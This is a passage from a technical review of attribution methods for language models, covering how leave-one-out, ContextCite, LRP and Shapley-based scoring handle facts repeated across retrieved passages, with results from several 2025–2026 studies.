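One LRP variant came first on two of the three models, and another came first on Gemma2-2B. Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on one model and did worse than random on another. LRP had an advantage because the researchers chose its rules for each model with the same masking test used to compare the methods.

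Genes that mark the same cell type are often active together, so some of them may well be redundant. The study did not test this by removing such genes separately and together. It examined marker genes shared by two closely related cell types, using a form of LRP that assigns relevance to combinations of genes. The shared markers had almost no relevance when the researchers left out interactions with other genes. The markers therefore seemed to provide little evidence alone, whereas redundant genes would each be informative alone.

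Another comparison, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), attributed outputs to internal components. It trained a ranking directly, by repeatedly choosing a random number $k$ and adjusting the components' scores so that keeping roughly the top $k$ preserved the output. On a public benchmark, this method outperformed gradient × input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and GIM. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the others' activations with those from a different prompt. If either of two heads is enough to preserve the output (an OR), a method can rank one high and the other last without lowering its score.

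Neither of the 2026 comparisons therefore tested redundancy directly, nor did the BERT study or RelP's comparison with activation patching. Edin and colleagues did test it directly, by removing inputs together, and McGrath and colleagues tested whether layers compensate for one another.

The difference between relevance and the effect of removing an input matters to people who use relevance to measure reliance. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use AttnLRP to measure how much a model's answer depends on an image or recording compared with text. They then shift relevance toward the image or recording while the model writes, which made the model's answers more accurate. But if a caption and an image each contain enough evidence for an answer, a low score for the image does not show that the answer needed the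 caption. Running the model without the caption, without the image and without both would show whether either was enough.

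## Repeated evidence in documents read by language models

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages are the model's inputs, and they often repeat one another because the search looks for text on a single subject. If two passages both give the year a bridge opened, the model can still answer correctly with only one of them.

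A prompt with four passages instead of five still looks like an ordinary prompt, so removing a passage is less likely than removing pixels to produce an input unlike the training data.

### Leave-one-out and ContextCite

Leave-one-out removes one passage or sentence at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a variant that compares the model's full probability distribution for each word of the answer with and without the sentence. If two sentences state the same fact, removing just one of them barely changes either measure, so both sentences score close to zero.

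ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random sets of passages and fits a sparse linear model to the results. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a run keeps passage $i$ and 0 if it removes it, and let $f(m)$ measure how likely the original answer is. Over $K$ runs, a fit of this kind chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(m^{(k)}) - b - \sum_i w_i\, m_i^{(k)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

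The weight $w_i$ is the score of passage $i$. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which sets small weights to zero so that the explanation includes only a few passages.

As in the earlier fit to random removals, two redundant passages get a weight of 0.5 each before the penalty, and the weight halves with every further copy. When each passage has an even chance of being kept, the penalty lowers every weight by $4\lambda$, stopping at zero. If the output is between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the reduction is 0.04. Six copies would each have a weight of about 0.03 before the penalty, so the penalty would reduce all six to zero.

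In the gene experiment, the Lasso tended to select one gene from each correlated group. It should not do this with copied passages, because its input columns record which passages each run kept, and these columns are independent even when the texts are identical.

### When a second copy adds nothing

These predictions assume that the model treats repeated passages like an OR. This seems roughly true for exact copies. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four language models up to five documents about invented events. Without documents, the models almost never answered correctly, so correct answers had to come from the documents. Adding copies of a document did not significantly improve correctness, and neither did adding paraphrases written by another language model.

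Documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, raised correctness by 17% to 47%. A check had confirmed that GPT-4o could answer from each document alone, but the models tested were much smaller, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Two documents can therefore be redundant for a strong model while a weaker model still benefits from having both.

An exact copy of a passage can be redundant for a model's answer but still affect its confidence. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, removed, replaced or duplicated one retrieved passage at a time. Duplicating a passage often left the answer unchanged but altered how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

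For questions that draw on two supporting passages, they also removed both, which did far more damage than removing either one. They describe this as a non-additive interaction, but removing two independent passages also does more damage than removing either alone. Testing for non-additivity requires comparing the joint loss with the sum of the two single losses.

### How often documents repeat a fact

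*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common repetition is in two benchmarks that mark where each answer comes from. MMLongBench-Doc asks questions about long PDF files, and MMDocRAG supplies 15 candidate quotations, some of them images, for each question. In one document, a chart on page 7 shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marks only that chart, but the same percentage also appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

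The audit covered 220 questions from the first benchmark and 200 from the second. It broke each answer into the facts needed to derive it, then looked for every copy of those facts, meaning any passage that establishes one of them on its own. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, while "about a third" in place of 33% counts only as a loose copy.

In MMLongBench-Doc's test sample, 19.5% of the 154 applicable questions had a strict copy outside the marked location. In MMDocRAG, an unmarked quotation supplied a required fact in 28.1% of questions. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 54% of questions had one, and rare in tutorial slides, at 4%. In 16 of the 30 affected test questions, the copy was in a different medium, typically a sentence restating a chart.

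The language model Claude made all the annotations, following a written protocol. Two people independently re-annotated 60 questions. They confirmed 28 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having strict copies, and both found copies in 4 of the 30 that it had labelled copy-free. Correcting for these errors raises the rates to about 30–33% and 34–36%, although the correction is based on few questions. An earlier sample of 60 questions, which the researchers used to develop the protocol, had a rate of 43%.

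These copies distort benchmarks that accept only one location. Among questions with a copy on another page, the search method BM25 ranked a marked page first for 19.6%, but ranked a page containing the required fact first for 43.5%. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies in MMDocRAG, 11.4% of the pairwise orderings among 65 competitive systems reversed. One system rose from 20th to 4th, partly because the original scoring penalised systems for citing only one of several marked copies.

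The same problem affects tests of attribution methods. Li and colleagues count an attribution as correct if its top-ranked sentence is one the benchmark marks. If the document repeats the fact elsewhere, an attribution that ranks the unmarked copy first counts as incorrect.

### Masking one copy or all of them

Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages and asked the questions again. They used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts that appeared to be stated only in the marked location. Each model saw six pages, including the page with the copy if there was one. Three models read images of the pages with grey boxes over the masked lines, and the fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text.

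The table gives the percentage of questions with copies that each model still answered correctly after masking, counting only those it answered correctly before. The last column shows the controls.

| Model | Questions | Marked location masked | All known copies masked | Controls, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
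| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was masked, but not when every copy was masked. Masking an equal area of random text changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result.

The samples are small, and the masks missed some evidence. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a preset validity check because too many of their control answers survived. In most of those cases, the fact was still somewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such leftover evidence lets an answer survive both masks, which reduces the measured effect of copies.

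Some applications depend on the single-location test. EVICT, for example, decides whether a model should answer by masking the region the model cites, and abstains if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked location, EVICT would reject 86% of its correct answers to questions where the document contains copies of the fact. The model's own citations were too inaccurate to test this directly, since only 18% of the boxes it drew overlapped the fact.

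Masking can also remove redundant cases from a benchmark before anyone tests a method on it. DocAttriBench identifies the correct region by masking page elements one at a time, and filters out ambiguous questions. Among the single-page questions Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without a copy but only 37% of those with one. They did not have the benchmark's filtering records, so they report this as an association.

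### Which copy did the model read?

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that masking studies often run together:

- Is this region necessary? Masking the region alone answers this.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Masking every copy of the fact answers this.
- Which copy did the model read? No combination of masks answers this.

Masking can't show which of two redundant regions a model uses when both are present. Suppose regions A and B both state the fact. One model uses A, and uses B only if A is missing. Another does the reverse, and a third combines the two. All three answer correctly if either region is present and fail if both are masked. Leave-one-out, ContextCite and Shapley values use only the results of these masks, so they give all three models the same scores.

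If an analyst changes the value in A, the value the model outputs shows which region it uses when the two regions conflict, but the model may not use the same region when they agree.

ContextCite divided the credit for a repeated fact among its copies. Yuan and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B with 128 random removals, keeping each block of text half the time. When a fact had copies, the marked block scored 10.1 on average, compared with 32.8 in the controls. All the copies together scored 30.6, close to the control score, but less than a third of that went to the marked block. The marked block's best rank averaged 13.0, compared with 2.7 in the controls.

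Splitting the credit equally between two copies would not by itself push a block down to 13th place, because each copy should still outrank irrelevant text. Noise probably contributed, since random errors can more easily obscure a smaller score. Block scores from 64 and 128 removals had a correlation of only 0.46. The comparison between the two groups is only approximate because they contain different questions and the raw scores are not adjusted for answer length.

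Gradients and relevance propagation are computed from the run in which both copies are present, so they could in principle distinguish models that masking cannot. None of these studies tested either kind of method on passages that repeat a fact. Li and colleagues included MIRAGE, which uses gradients to trace an answer to words in the context, but they compared it with other methods on standard question sets without planted copies.

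### Masking copies as a set

Masking every copy requires knowing where the copies are, which ordinary benchmarks don't record. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. A vision-language model reads the region under test and extracts the fact it provides, along with key numbers or phrases. A text search finds other blocks that may state the same fact, and the model checks each one. The test then masks the accepted blocks together with the original region.

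The next table gives the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct under each mask. All the masks cover whole blocks of text, so the last row differs slightly from the earlier results.

| What the test masks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked location only | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| Marked location and copies found automatically | 37.9 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Marked location and every block with a key number or phrase | 20.7 | 19.2 | 8.0 |
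| All annotated copies | 24.1 | 23.1 | 20.0 |

Masking the blocks found by the automatic search closed about 78% of the gap in survival between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. Masking the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. Masking every block that contained a key number or phrase lowered survival further, but it covered three times the area. Only 27% of the extra blocks were copies, compared with 61% for the checked search, because a number such as 41% can appear in a report many times with different meanings.

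Across whole documents, the search found only about half of the pages with copies, short of the 70% target. It did better in the masking test because it only had to find copies within six pages. An answer that stays the same after automatic masking may therefore still depend on a copy the search missed.

### Facts the model already knows

A language model may also have learned the answer during training. Its memory then acts as another copy of the evidence, which the analyst cannot mask. If only one passage gives the year a bridge opened, but the model learned that year in training, deleting the passage does not change the model's answer.

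The model's memory of an answer affects the total credit the passages receive, as well as how that credit is divided among them. If the model answers correctly with all the passages and with none, completeness requires the passages' scores to sum to zero. The capped sum had the same problem when the baseline already contained one of the redundant inputs.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers come from by changing a value, usually a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. They labelled a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original value. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation.

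The first version of the test changed the body of each passage but not the title, so a copy of the original year remained in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

They then checked whether attribution scores could separate claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim based on memory as more likely to be from memory than a randomly chosen claim based on the passages. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

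| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when all passages are removed | 0.697–0.877 |
| Leave-one-out over passages | 0.541–0.667 |
| Whether any retrieved passage supports the claim | 0.452–0.553 |
| ContextCite, on Qwen2.5-7B only | 0.507 |

Redundancy is a likely reason for the weak results. Removing one passage has little effect whether the answer came from the model's memory or from a passage that another one repeats. Abbas and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by varying the number of copies. ContextCite's result comes from one model with only 35 claims from memory, with a 95% interval of 0.413 to 0.605. Abbas and colleagues' labels do not identify which passage a model used, so these figures do not measure how well a method chooses between passages.

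Even the best signal mainly measures whether the model can produce the original value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the claims. Changing the passages still made it switch to the false value for 191 of these, so passages that were not needed for the original answer could override it.

The labels depend on how much the researchers changed the value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test labeled 4.6% of claims as coming from memory when the researchers moved a year by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage but reject an implausible date, and the test would then count its answer as coming from memory.

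Using invented facts, as Ross and colleagues did, avoids the problem. With a real document, an analyst can at least ask the question without supplying the document, but this may not reveal everything the model can recall. Yuan and colleagues attributed five of GPT-6.1's surviving control answers to recall of a public source, although the model had failed those questions without the document. The rest of the document may have prompted the recall.

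### Shapley values for passages

Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values split credit between redundant passages, but computing them exactly requires running the model on every combination of passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses an approximation that treats documents as independent, and notes that this is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

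In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare leave-one-out with Shapley values on a constructed example. The question is about the current dose of a painkiller and who set it. Two sentences give the dose and two others name the official. Leave-one-out scored these four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as irrelevant sentences on hallway lighting and lost access cards. Their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. A sentence cancelling the old dose had no duplicate, and it scored 1.2 with leave-one-out and 1.3 with Shapley values.

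Choosing between leave-one-out and Shapley values made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks. In three comparisons of how well each method ranked relevant sentences above irrelevant ones, Shapley values scored 0.0003 to 0.0045 higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sampling error can cancel this advantage. In a test with five relevant sentences hidden in a long text, leave-one-out had an average recall of 0.685, while Shapley values had 0.655 when estimated from 50 random orders and 0.688 from 1,000.

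These scores describe a small network trained to predict how useful a set of sentences is, rather than the language model that writes the answer. Training pushed this small network's Shapley values for relevant sentences above those for irrelevant ones, which may also have favoured Shapley values in the comparison.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, want to use Shapley values to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an AI-written answer. Their method splits the answer into key points, and a language model scores how well each source $i$ supports each point $j$. The value of a set of sources $S$ is

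$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the support score and $w_j$ is the weight of the point. Only the best available source counts for each point, so a second copy adds nothing. Two sources that support a single point with scores of 1 and 0.9 receive 0.55 and 0.45, as in the earlier calculation for a maximum. Sorting the support scores is enough to compute these values exactly, without running the model on every combination.

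On 295 questions with six sources each, MaxShapley matched human relevance labels better than leave-one-out on all three datasets. On one dataset, its agreement with the labels reached 0.88 with 5.4% of the text processing needed for exact Shapley values. The datasets were not built to test duplicates, so these results do not show how much of the advantage came from handling redundancy.

MaxShapley does not test whether the model used a source. It assigns credit using only the question, the sources and the finished answer, so a page that supports the answer gets credit even if the model answered from memory. That may be acceptable for paying publishers, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

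Equal sharing also rewards duplication. If articles from two publishers each fully support the only key point, each publisher gets half the payment. If one of them posts the same article on a second site and the search retrieves all three pages, each page gets a third, so that publisher's share rises to two thirds. Counting the two identical pages as one source would prevent this, but the payment system would first have to detect that they are copies.
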